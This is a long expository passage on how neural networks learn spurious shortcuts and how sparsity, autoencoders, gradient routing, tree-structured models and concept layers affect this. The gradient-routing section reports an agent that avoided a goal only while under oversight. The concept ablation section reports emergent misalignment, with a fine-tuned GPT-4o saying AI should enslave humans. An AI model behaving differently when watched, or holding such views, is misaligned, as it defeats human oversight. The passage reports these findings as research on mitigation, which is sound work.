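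Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, but that does not seem to fully explain the larger gap. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when tested on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version. Noise and blur, which leave the link between object and background intact, reduced accuracy roughly in proportion to each network's normal level, whereas photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions caused a disproportionate drop.

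In the earlier experiments that added noise to either the object or the background, Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained ResNets were the least sensitive to the object relative to the background. Heatmaps would not have revealed this, because those networks' heatmaps overlapped with the object about as much as the other networks' did.

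## Separating features inside the network

Removing a spurious feature from a network is easy only if the network represents that feature in one place, which most networks don't do. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and many neurons are often involved in representing one feature. Switching off the neurons that respond to the ocean may therefore also make the network worse at recognizing gulls. Several research groups train networks to keep features separate, or try to separate the features of already trained networks.

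### Superposition

A common explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has a direction, which is a pattern of activity across several neurons, and the directions of different features overlap. These overlaps rarely cause confusion if few features occur at the same time.

Suppose two neurons have to represent a waterbird, the ocean and a forest. The network can place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

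| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1 | 0 |
| Ocean | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Forest | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect the waterbird from neuron 1's activity, which is 1 for a waterbird alone. The ocean alone gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. When a waterbird and a forest occur together, their directions add to (0.5, −0.87), so the waterbird signal drops by half.

Suppose someone removes the ocean feature by subtracting all activity along its direction. The activity for a waterbird in a forest is the sum (0.5, −0.87), which points opposite to the ocean's direction, so the subtraction leaves nothing. The network then represents this picture the same way as one with none of the three features. If each feature had its own neuron, setting the ocean neuron to zero would leave the other two unchanged.

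Putting features in separate neurons makes a shortcut easier to remove but, like a readable concept layer, doesn't train the network to avoid it. Whether separation makes a network more robust without any correction has to be tested under distribution shift.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, discourage superposition by limiting the connections between neurons. A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many others. They trained small language models on Python code while keeping most weights at zero. They start with a dense network and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they keep. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

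The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it when all other units were fixed at their average values. These units and their connections form a circuit. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with equal loss on the training text. Disabling only the few units in a circuit severely impaired the sparse model on that task, so the model depended on them.

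The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and passes on the second neuron's value.

Another circuit decides whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. A detector responds to every opening bracket, and the circuit averages the detector's value over all the text so far. Counting the open brackets would solve the task, but the average also depends on the length of the text. Two open brackets in 10 tokens (words or symbols) would give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens would give 0.05, less than the 0.1 for a single bracket in 10 tokens.

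Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make it add one too many. Both predictions were correct. Dense models of similar ability also made the error on long lists. The sparse model had thus learned a shortcut, and its readable structure let researchers find the shortcut but did not prevent it. The main experiments include no standard comparison of sparse and dense models under distribution shift.

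Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type.

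Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have roles that people can understand. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each describing when the weight matters. The researchers tested each function by restoring the weight only at the positions it picked out. A function passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the function picks out no more than half of all positions.

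The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a description that passed. The last column counts only weights whose description held up reliably across ten more samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
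| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Among weights with a large effect on the model's loss, 20 to 30% had readable roles in the sparse models, compared with 0 to 3% in the dense ones. The comparison between the two story models is the fairest, because they have the same architecture and training text. As an example of a readable role, one weight in the code model matters when the current word is "import" or "from". Descriptions like this explain when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

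All the new text came from the same source as the old, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim place distribution shift outside the scope of their study. They measured the sparse code model's loss as 2.34 on Python, 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. They did this only to check that their Python sample suited the model, and did not test a dense model for comparison. Neither study therefore shows whether weight sparsity makes a language model more or less robust.

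### What pruned networks lose

Older research on pruning image networks gives a reason to expect weight-sparse transformers to be less robust. Pruning removes weights from a network, usually those closest to zero, to make it smaller and reduce the compute needed to run it. Weight-sparse transformers have a different purpose, but they also have few weights.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. Removing 90% of a ResNet-50's weights lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. The largest losses were in a small subset of classes.

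Some of the images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed were poor tests. Even the unpruned networks were right about them only 39.8% of the time, and people judged 20% of them to have a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images.

Pruning also made networks more sensitive to distribution shift. A network with 90% of its weights removed lost about 5% of the unpruned network's accuracy on ordinary images. It lost 40% on images with one type of noise and 8% on images with altered brightness. Hooker and colleagues suggest that much of the capacity that seems excess in a network helps with unusual images.

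These losses can fall more heavily on rare groups. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned networks that recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are the rarest group. Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. Relative to the unpruned networks, the rate of wrongly labelling people as blond rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. The paper concludes that pruning preserves average accuracy by losing accuracy on rare groups.

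The paper's figures only partly support that conclusion. Non-blond men are a large group, and pruning raised the rate at which they were wrongly labelled blond only from 0.9% to about 1.4%. Before pruning, networks failed to recognise 62.7% of blond men as blond, and the reported increase puts the rate after pruning at about 68%. The failure rate for blond women rose more in both absolute and relative terms, from 19% to about 27%. Total error rose by almost the same proportion for men (24.5%) and women (24.7%). The difference by age was clearer, as error rose 49% for men not labelled as young and 8% for young men.

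Later research suggests that the damage depends on how much and how carefully a network is pruned. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that pruning can remove more than 90% of a network's weights without adding much bias, but that bias grows with further pruning. Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, still describe large losses for some groups. Their remedy limits how much each group's accuracy may differ between the dense and the sparse network, so the groups must be defined beforehand.

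### Pruning aimed at a shortcut

Pruning might instead improve worst-group accuracy if it removed the parts of a network that support a shortcut. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for parts that handle the exceptions in Waterbirds. Switching off the one, two or three filters with the largest gradients for each group in a ResNet-50 changed training accuracy by up to 12.0 percentage points in the minority groups and by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups. The 12.0-point change corresponds to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water.

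Accuracy on minority test images stayed relatively stable when the researchers altered such filters, so the filters seem to store particular training pictures rather than a general way of recognising landbirds. This fits the earlier explanation that networks memorise exceptions, but the network had classified only 48% of the landbirds on water correctly in training, so it had not memorised most of them.

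De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, search a trained network for a smaller network that relies less on a shortcut. Their method, BISE, learns an on-off switch for every neuron or filter and leaves the original weights unchanged. An auxiliary classifier tries to predict the spurious feature from the remaining activity. BISE adjusts the switches to minimise

J = L_r + γ · I(b̂, b)

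where L_r is the reweighted error on the task, b is the spurious feature, b̂ is the auxiliary classifier's prediction of it, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much the prediction reveals about the true value. The constant γ sets how strongly the method penalises that information. With two equally common classes and a shortcut that holds for 95% of each, an ordinary image gets a weight of 0.53 in L_r and an exception gets 10, about 19 times as much.

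The paper reports that, without retraining, the smaller networks compete with leading methods for reducing dataset bias, and that they surpass those methods after fine-tuning. Like last-layer retraining, BISE relies on task-relevant features the network has already learned, and it needs labels for the spurious feature and training images in which the shortcut fails.

The best amount of pruning varies. In the CelebA experiments of *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), worst-group accuracy was highest when about 40 to 50% of the weights were pruned. Average accuracy hardly changed up to 70%, and beyond that both accuracies fell. Instead of pruning a dense network, *REST* (2023) trains a sparse one from scratch on reweighted examples, on the theory that excess weights help a network memorise spurious features.

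Sparsity by itself does not determine whether a network becomes more robust. The sparsity methods that aim to improve worst-group accuracy also change the training objective, so any gains may not come from sparsity alone. A correlation between sparsity and robustness is also weak evidence that one causes the other, because Barsbey and colleagues found that large learning rates make networks both more robust to spurious correlations and easier to compress.

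### Features with a single meaning

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) directly tested the link between separate features and robustness. They compared ordinary features with monosemantic ones, which each have a single meaning, and used two methods to obtain the monosemantic features.

Contrastive learning pretrains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image and different features for different images. Non-negative contrastive learning adds a ReLU to the features, and most of them then respond mainly to images of one class.

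A sparse autoencoder instead works on a network that has already finished training. It turns the network's activity a into a longer list of features z, keeps only the few largest, and tries to reconstruct the original activity from them:

z = TopK(W_enc(a − b) + c), â = W_dec z + b

Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b and c to make the reconstruction â as close as possible to a. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to have a narrower meaning than an ordinary neuron does.

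Zhang and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, then trained linear classifiers on their features after replacing some labels with random wrong ones. Even when 90% of the labels are wrong, the correct label is still the most common one in each class, because the wrong labels are spread over the other 99. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Features | No wrong labels | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
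|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative contrastive learning | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |

In these experiments, monosemantic features barely reduced accuracy when all the labels were correct and raised it considerably when most were wrong. They also improved accuracy on test images with added noise, with larger gains as the noise grew stronger, and under some real-world distribution shifts. Fine-tuning with the same non-negative constraint improved accuracy when labelled images were scarce, by 3.9 points with a tenth of the data.

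These tests do not measure reliance on shortcuts, and the main experiments do not include worst-group accuracy. Resistance to wrong labels could even be a disadvantage. A network that classifies birds by background would predict "landbird" for a waterbird on land, so the correct label would resemble a labelling error. A method that reduces the influence of apparent labelling errors might also reduce the influence of these exceptions, which could correct the shortcut.

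The measure of single meaning has a similar problem, because a feature can have a single meaning and still be spurious. The measure is the share of images activating a feature that belong to the most common class among them. In the Waterbirds training set, a neuron that responded to every land background and nothing else would score 98%, because nearly all images with land backgrounds show landbirds.

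Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on two concepts, x₁ and x₂, and a single neuron. The label says which concept is larger. A monosemantic neuron represents x₁, and a neuron in superposition represents x₁ − x₂. They measure how well a neuron separates the classes by

J = |μ₀ − μ₁| / (σ₀σ₁)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the neuron's average values in the two classes and σ₀ and σ₁ its standard deviations. With correct labels, the neuron in superposition scores higher. Wrong labels lower both scores, but they lower the monosemantic neuron's score more slowly, and it is ahead once at least 25% of the labels are wrong.

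This result depends on the scale of the neuron's values. Halving x₁ − x₂ doubles its J and gives it the higher J again, although a linear classifier could make the same predictions from either version. The sign of x₁ − x₂ also gives the correct label no matter how many training labels are wrong. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the benefit than the theorem.

The researchers also tested language models, using a fine-tuning method with added ReLUs to encourage sparse changes. After fine-tuning on film reviews, a score for harmful responses fell from 4.83 to 3.53 with this method but rose to 7.90 with the standard version. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the two versions barely differed, at 6.04 and 6.12.

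### Sparse autoencoder features under shift

In language models, sparse autoencoder features have mostly failed to make classifiers more robust. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B to detect properties of a text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They expected separate, readable features to be a useful inductive bias when data are scarce, labels are wrong or the test texts differ from the training texts.

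One study compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary probes, including logistic regression on the model's raw activations, across 113 datasets. For each dataset, the autoencoder probes used the features whose average values differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 features. Adding these probes to a researcher's set of methods did not improve average performance when data was plentiful, when it was scarce, or when the classes were unequal in size. When labels were wrong, the autoencoder probes also did worse on average than logistic regression.

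The researchers tested the probes under distribution shift on eight datasets. For three, they translated the test texts into other languages. For another three, they changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The remaining two came with harder test versions. Logistic regression on raw activity generally did better than the autoencoder probes on the shifted texts.

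A spurious feature in the probe could have caused the failures. To test this, the researchers had one language model describe the eight leading features for each of three tasks and another rank them by relevance. They then removed the least relevant features. In two of the tasks, keeping only the top feature raised AUC under shift by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

The larger problem was that relevant features did not cover the whole concept. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, where guessing gives 0.5. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English text but omitted this limit.

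Readable sparse autoencoder features helped reveal a shortcut in one dataset. A feature that separated AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. But Kantamneni and colleagues found the same pattern by checking which words and symbols most strongly activated an ordinary logistic regression probe. They regard their study as one rigorous test, not a general verdict on sparse autoencoders.

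### Gradient routing

An autoencoder looks for separate features after a network has mixed them. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead decide before training where the network will learn something. Normally, every example can update every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, so that chosen examples update only chosen parts of the network:

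∂̃L/∂v = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ · (∂̃L/∂u) · (∂u/∂v)

Here L is the loss, v is a unit, the sum runs over the units u that receive v's output, and the tilde marks a routed gradient. The factor αᵥᵤ is 1 in ordinary training, and setting it to 0 for an example blocks that example's update along the connection from v to u. The mask affects only the updates, not how the network computes its output.

Labels for a small part of the data can be enough to keep a feature in one part of the network. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues restricted updates for the word "California" to a single entry of the model's internal state, across 13 layers. After training, the same entry was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted updates for these words. They call this absorption, and suggest that once the chosen part has learned a useful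 feature, it also reduces the error on related examples, leaving little gradient for learning the feature elsewhere. This resembles gradient starvation, but here the effect helps keep a feature in one place.

Once a feature is confined to a known part of the network, researchers can delete it. In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories, routed stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, and then removed those neurons. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, this reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. It also made the model perform worse on other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of routed data.

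Their reinforcement learning experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with two goals, Diamond and Ghost. The researchers wanted the agent to go to Diamond, but they could check which goal it had reached only in some episodes. The agent's input always included whether each goal was under oversight, meaning that the researchers could check whether the agent had reached it. This information could act as a spurious feature, because an agent could learn to avoid Ghost only when Ghost was under oversight.

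An agent trained in the ordinary way received −1 for reaching Ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching a goal in any other case. It learned to avoid Ghost when the goal was under oversight and to go to a nearby Ghost when it was not. Training only on the episodes that the researchers could check also failed, even when it ran much longer.

For gradient routing, the agent had two small networks, called experts, and a gate that set how much each contributed to its actions. When the agent reached a goal under oversight, training updated only the one of the two experts assigned to that goal, and pushed the gate to give that expert more weight. All other episodes updated the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers steered the agent by switching off the Ghost expert.

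The remaining Diamond expert performed reasonably well when only 1% of goals had been under oversight. At 5%, it performed as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight. The agent had learned to reach both goals, but the two behaviours were separate enough for the researchers to remove one.

Developers must know in advance which behaviours or topics they want to separate, so the method would not isolate a shortcut that nobody has identified. They must also label some examples of each behaviour or topic, and choose where in the network to apply the masks and how strong to make them. The results are sensitive to these choices. The method also requires the agent to behave coherently after the removal, which Cloud and colleagues do not expect to hold in general.

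### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. This broad misbehaviour after narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

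The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broader one, "act with bad intentions". In a modified version of the examples, users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The code was the same, but the examples no longer suggested bad intentions.

Changing the data in this way is not always practical. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced an alternative in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They first look for directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to unwanted concepts. Candidates come from a sparse autoencoder or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. A person or a language model then judges what each direction represents from the texts that activate it. During fine-tuning,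 the method removes the unwanted directions from the activity h:

h′ = h − VVᵀh

The columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the unwanted directions. Later layers receive h′ instead of h, so fine-tuning has to fit the examples without using the removed information at that point.

The method reduced misaligned responses by a factor of ten without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task it was fine-tuned on. Casademunt and colleagues also applied it to two multiple-choice tasks with spurious correlations in the training data.

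Unlike last-layer retraining, concept ablation fine-tuning needs no examples in which the shortcut fails. However, someone must recognise the unwanted concept among the candidate directions before the final fine-tuning. Concept layers in language models avoid this search by naming concepts during training, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning takes its directions from a model that was not designed to be interpretable.

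The quality of those directions limits the method. If an unwanted concept overlaps with a useful one, removing it also damages the useful one, as removing the ocean did in the two-neuron example. A direction may also cover only part of a concept. Removing a feature that responds to "living room" only in English would leave the French phrase available to the model.

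## Tree structure and concept layers in language models

Single words and their positions can serve as shortcuts in language models, much as backgrounds can in image models, but a sentence has no background to mask out. Some interpretable language models combine words along the sentence's grammatical structure. Others pass each prediction through word senses or named concepts.

### Shortcuts in text

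In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "The judge thanked the lawyer yesterday". A model can do well by answering "follows" whenever the second sentence only repeats words from the first. This rule fails if the first sentence is changed to "The judge was thanked by the lawyer". In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS from pairs with this kind of word overlap. BERT and three other models trained on MultiNLI answered "follows" for most of them, even when that was wrong.

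A classifier can also use a topic as a shortcut. In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sentiment classifier that treats any review about food as positive, even one that complains of soggy breading. To measure such effects, they had GPT-4o label the topics in film reviews and Yelp business reviews. They then trained classifiers on reviews whose topics best predicted the sentiment and tested them on reviews whose topics predicted it least.

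One remedy trains a small network to remove the topic from the classifier's internal representation of a text, until another classifier can no longer identify it. A third network reconstructs the original representation, so that other information survives. These aims conflict because a perfect reconstruction would also restore the topic. A weight sets the balance between them. The method raised the F1 score by about 10 points on film reviews and 2 points on Yelp. The experiments used classifiers fine-tuned for a single task, so they do not show which shortcuts current chat models use.

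Kocak and colleagues note that some of these correlations are worth keeping. For instance, humorous film reviews are mostly positive, and a classifier may reasonably use that. Researchers also study artificial grammar tasks, partly because evidence and shortcuts are rarely easy to separate in real reviews.

### Turning statements into questions

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to turn English statements into questions. "The newt does move" becomes "Does the newt move?" An auxiliary is a helping verb such as "does", and two rules produce the right question here: move the first auxiliary to the front, or move the auxiliary of the main verb. They differ on a sentence such as "The newt that doesn't sleep does move":

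- Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does the newt that doesn't sleep move?"
- Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't the newt that sleep does move?"

The training data contained no questions of this kind. The networks saw statements with a clause after the subject only in a second task, which was to copy the statement unchanged. Both rules therefore fit all the training data, just as bird and background would both predict the label in Waterbirds if the exceptions were removed. The test used only sentences for which the two rules produce different questions, and the first word of the network's question showed which rule it had followed.

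A second task tested whether a network preferred grammatical structure in general. The network had to put sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb should agree with its subject ("zebra swims"), but the training examples fit equally well with a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun, which here would give "yaks swim".

McCoy and colleagues tested three kinds of recurrent network, which read a sentence word by word and update an internal state: simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs. Some versions had attention, which lets the network look back at the whole input while it writes the output. The researchers also built a tree network from GRUs that follows a parse tree, a diagram of how words group into phrases. The network combines "the" and "newt" into one vector, then keeps combining vectors into larger phrases until one vector represents the whole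 sentence. It then builds the output by splitting vectors in reverse. The main auxiliary stays near the top of the tree however long the clause before it is.

The table shows how often networks followed the structural rule, as a median over 100 training runs.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
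| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, no attention, brackets in the text marking the phrases | 35% | 0% |
| ON-LSTM, designed to form its own soft tree | 5% | 5% |
| Tree network with wrong trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree network with correct trees | 99% | 94% |

Only the tree network with correct trees followed the structural rule on both tasks. The two recurrent networks that mostly got the questions right always used the nearest noun in the tense task, so they had no general bias toward structure. Neither a tree-shaped design nor phrase information was enough on its own. The trees also had to guide both halves of the network. When only the half that reads the statement used a tree, the network scored 13% on questions.

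The tree network could still learn the positional rule. When the researchers trained it on data that clearly supported moving the first auxiliary, it did so with 100% accuracy. Its design gave it a strong bias against this rule, but training data could override that bias. However, the researchers had supplied the correct tree for every input and output sentence. As with the outlines of birds, much of the robustness came from information that the original task did not contain.

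Details unrelated to grammar also mattered. An LSTM's internal state can grow without limit, which makes it easier to count words and so track positions. When McCoy and colleagues bounded that state, an LSTM with attention by position moved the main auxiliary 43% of the time instead of 5%. Removing the bound from the matching GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%. Depending on the random starting point, scores for the simple recurrent network with attention by content ranged from 17% to 90%.

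### Stacks instead of parse trees

A network with a suitable kind of memory might not need ready-made trees. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) add a stack to neural networks. A stack is a memory in which the last item stored is the first one retrieved, and many parsing programs use one. A network can store the subject on the stack, put the words of an inserted clause on top, and remove them when the clause ends. The subject is then on top again, however long the clause was.

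Gradient descent cannot train a hard choice between storing and removing, so the network does each to a degree. In the simpler of their two designs, it assigns probabilities to pushing a new vector v onto the stack, leaving the stack alone, and popping the top item off. If s₁ and s₂ are the top two items before the step, the network then reads

r = p_push · v + p_keep · s₁ + p_pop · s₂

With probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, for example, the reading is mostly the second item. The other design tracks many possible sequences of pushes and pops at once, so it represents a distribution over possible parses.

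These networks learned only from sentences, without parse trees or instructions on when to push and pop. Transformers with the second kind of stack generalised best on several tasks. On the question task, one stack-augmented model produced the entire question correctly 32% of the time on average, whereas earlier networks without parse trees typically scored 0%. The tree network with correct trees had reached 69% on this stricter measure. A stack therefore gives a weaker preference for structure than correct trees do, but it requires much less information from people.

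### Long training and the training objective

Earlier papers, including *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), concluded that ordinary transformers fail these tests. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that the training runs had been too short. Researchers usually stop training when accuracy no longer improves on held-out data similar to the training data. The linear and hierarchical rules both score perfectly on such data, so researchers can't tell from this accuracy whether the network's rule is still changing.

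When training continued to 300,000 steps, average accuracy on the shifted sentences rose from under 40% to somewhat under 90% for questions, and from under 50% to somewhat under 80% for tense. Some runs were almost perfect. Networks of medium depth learned the rule most often, while very shallow or very deep ones rarely or never did. Long training does not always remove shortcuts, as the results on the collages of digits and photographs showed.

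Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a tree-shaped network could approximate each transformer's internal computation. For every transformer, the best-matching trees were close to the correct grammar, but only the transformers whose computation was most tree-like applied the structural rule well to new sentences. Finding the right structure inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

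The training objective helps explain the conflicting results. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on transformers trained from scratch. In language modelling, the network learns to predict every word of both the statement and the question, so in an example of 21 words and symbols, errors on all 21 count. The sequence-to-sequence objective used in the earlier studies counts only errors in the question, which is the last 10.

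Models trained with any of the objectives were nearly perfect on ordinary test sentences, but only language modelling consistently led them to learn the structural rule across the five tasks. Models trained on language modelling averaged about 75% accuracy on shifted sentences for both questions and tense, and some runs reached 100%. A GRU trained on language modelling also learned the structural rule for questions, so the effect does not depend on the transformer design.

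The case for modelling whole sentences resembles the case for generative classifiers, which have to account for the whole image and not just its label. To explain why modelling whole sentences favours structure, Ahuja and colleagues compared artificial grammars that could have generated the data, scoring each on its simplicity and how well it fit. Moving the first auxiliary looks like the simpler rule on its own, but a grammar built from phrases can describe all the sentences more compactly because it reuses the same phrase in different positions. The transformers tended to learn the structural rule when the phrase-based grammar scored better, and failed to learn it in a dataset where that grammar did not.

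Through most of training, the researchers could find one part of a transformer that followed the structural rule and another that followed the positional rule. Partway through, the full network moved the main auxiliary on only 30% of the shifted questions. Switching off some of its attention heads, without changing any weights, left a smaller network that followed the structural rule 100% of the time, and switching off a different set left one that followed it 0% of the time. As with last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, the network already contained what it needed to follow the structural rule, but choosing the right heads took 100 test-like examples on which the rules disagree. When the researchers added 10,000 such examples to the training data, they could no longer find a part that followed the positional rule.

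### What the training sentences reveal

The copied statements matter as much as the questions. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) varied these statements while keeping the questions the same. A centre-embedded sentence has a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". To predict "are", a network has to connect the verb with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet". When none of the copied statements were centre-embedded, all 50 training runs failed to learn the structural rule for questions. When all of them were, the networks strongly favoured that rule.

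The copied statements never show which auxiliary to move, but they show that the language depends on structure. Ordinary transformers learn the shortcut when this indirect evidence is missing, so their success is not due to the architecture alone.

Mixtures of the two kinds of statement gave unstable results. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences was perfect in every run, but accuracy on the shifted sentences sometimes fluctuated during training. In the runs that settled, accuracy on the shifted sentences ended at either 100% or 0%, and with some mixtures the random starting point alone determined which. Testing a single trained model can therefore give a misleading picture of what a design and dataset usually produce.

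Natural text is less favourable to learning structural rules than these artificial languages. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) reports that LSTMs and transformers formed questions by word order and the identity of individual words after training on the kinds of sentences children hear. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a preference for structure carries over from one language to another. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text in one language, then on English text without the sentences that reveal the structural rule for verb agreement. The table shows how often the model preferred the correct English verb form in artificial test sentences, where guessing gives 50%.

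| First language | No revealing sentences in the first language | Revealing sentences included |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Evidence in a foreign language raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, and on a smaller test with natural sentences, German evidence lowered it by 2.5 points. The benefit depended on shared vocabulary. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used English twice but gave its words different internal codes the second time, the transfer failed. The model had learned patterns tied more to particular words than to abstract sentence structure. A designer therefore cannot count on evidence from one kind of text to prevent a shortcut in another.

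### Word senses and short concept lists

Parse trees make the grouping of words readable but not the meaning that the network assigns to them. Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, address the meaning. They give each word several sense vectors and predict the next word from a weighted sum:

o = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗⱼ · C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the word at position j, and αₗⱼ is its weight. A word's senses are the same in every text, so a person can study one, reduce it and expect a similar effect in other texts. Hewitt and colleagues reduced a sense of job titles such as "nurse" that influenced whether the model continued with "he" or "she", and the model's gender bias decreased. However, a transformer computes the weights from the whole text. If a spurious cue leads it to give a sense more weight, the sum shows the weight but doesn't identify the cue.

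Other designs use named concepts. Sun and colleagues (2025) built concept bottlenecks for text from concept lists that ChatGPT generated, using categories such as sport and business to classify news. Such lists suit one narrow task, but a model that writes general text needs more concepts than anyone can list. Concept bottleneck generative models (Ismail and colleagues, 2024) therefore add a channel for unnamed information, and an extra loss term pushes that information to differ from the named concepts.

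### Steerling-8B

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs. The model writes by filling in blocks of 64 masked words or word pieces instead of always predicting the next one. An automatic system labelled its training text with more than 33,000 named concepts. In a blind test, people rated how well concept names fitted sets of characteristic words. The system's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

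The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final layer that scores each possible word. It splits the transformer's output h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, with k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ, û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ and ε = h − k̂ − û

Each named concept i has a learned vector Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The unnamed concepts, three times as numerous, have vectors Uⱼ and activations uⱼ. The remainder ε holds whatever the concepts leave out. Since the final layer is linear, the score of a word y is the sum of three exact contributions:

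score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y is the final layer's weight vector for y.

A person can therefore see how much the concept "food" adds to the score of the word "positive". But the sum covers only the last step of the computation. If nearly all the food reviews in the training data were favourable, the transformer might learn to activate a concept such as "praise" whenever food comes up, just as a "webbed feet" entry can respond to water. The explanation would then show "praise" as the reason for a positive verdict and omit food.

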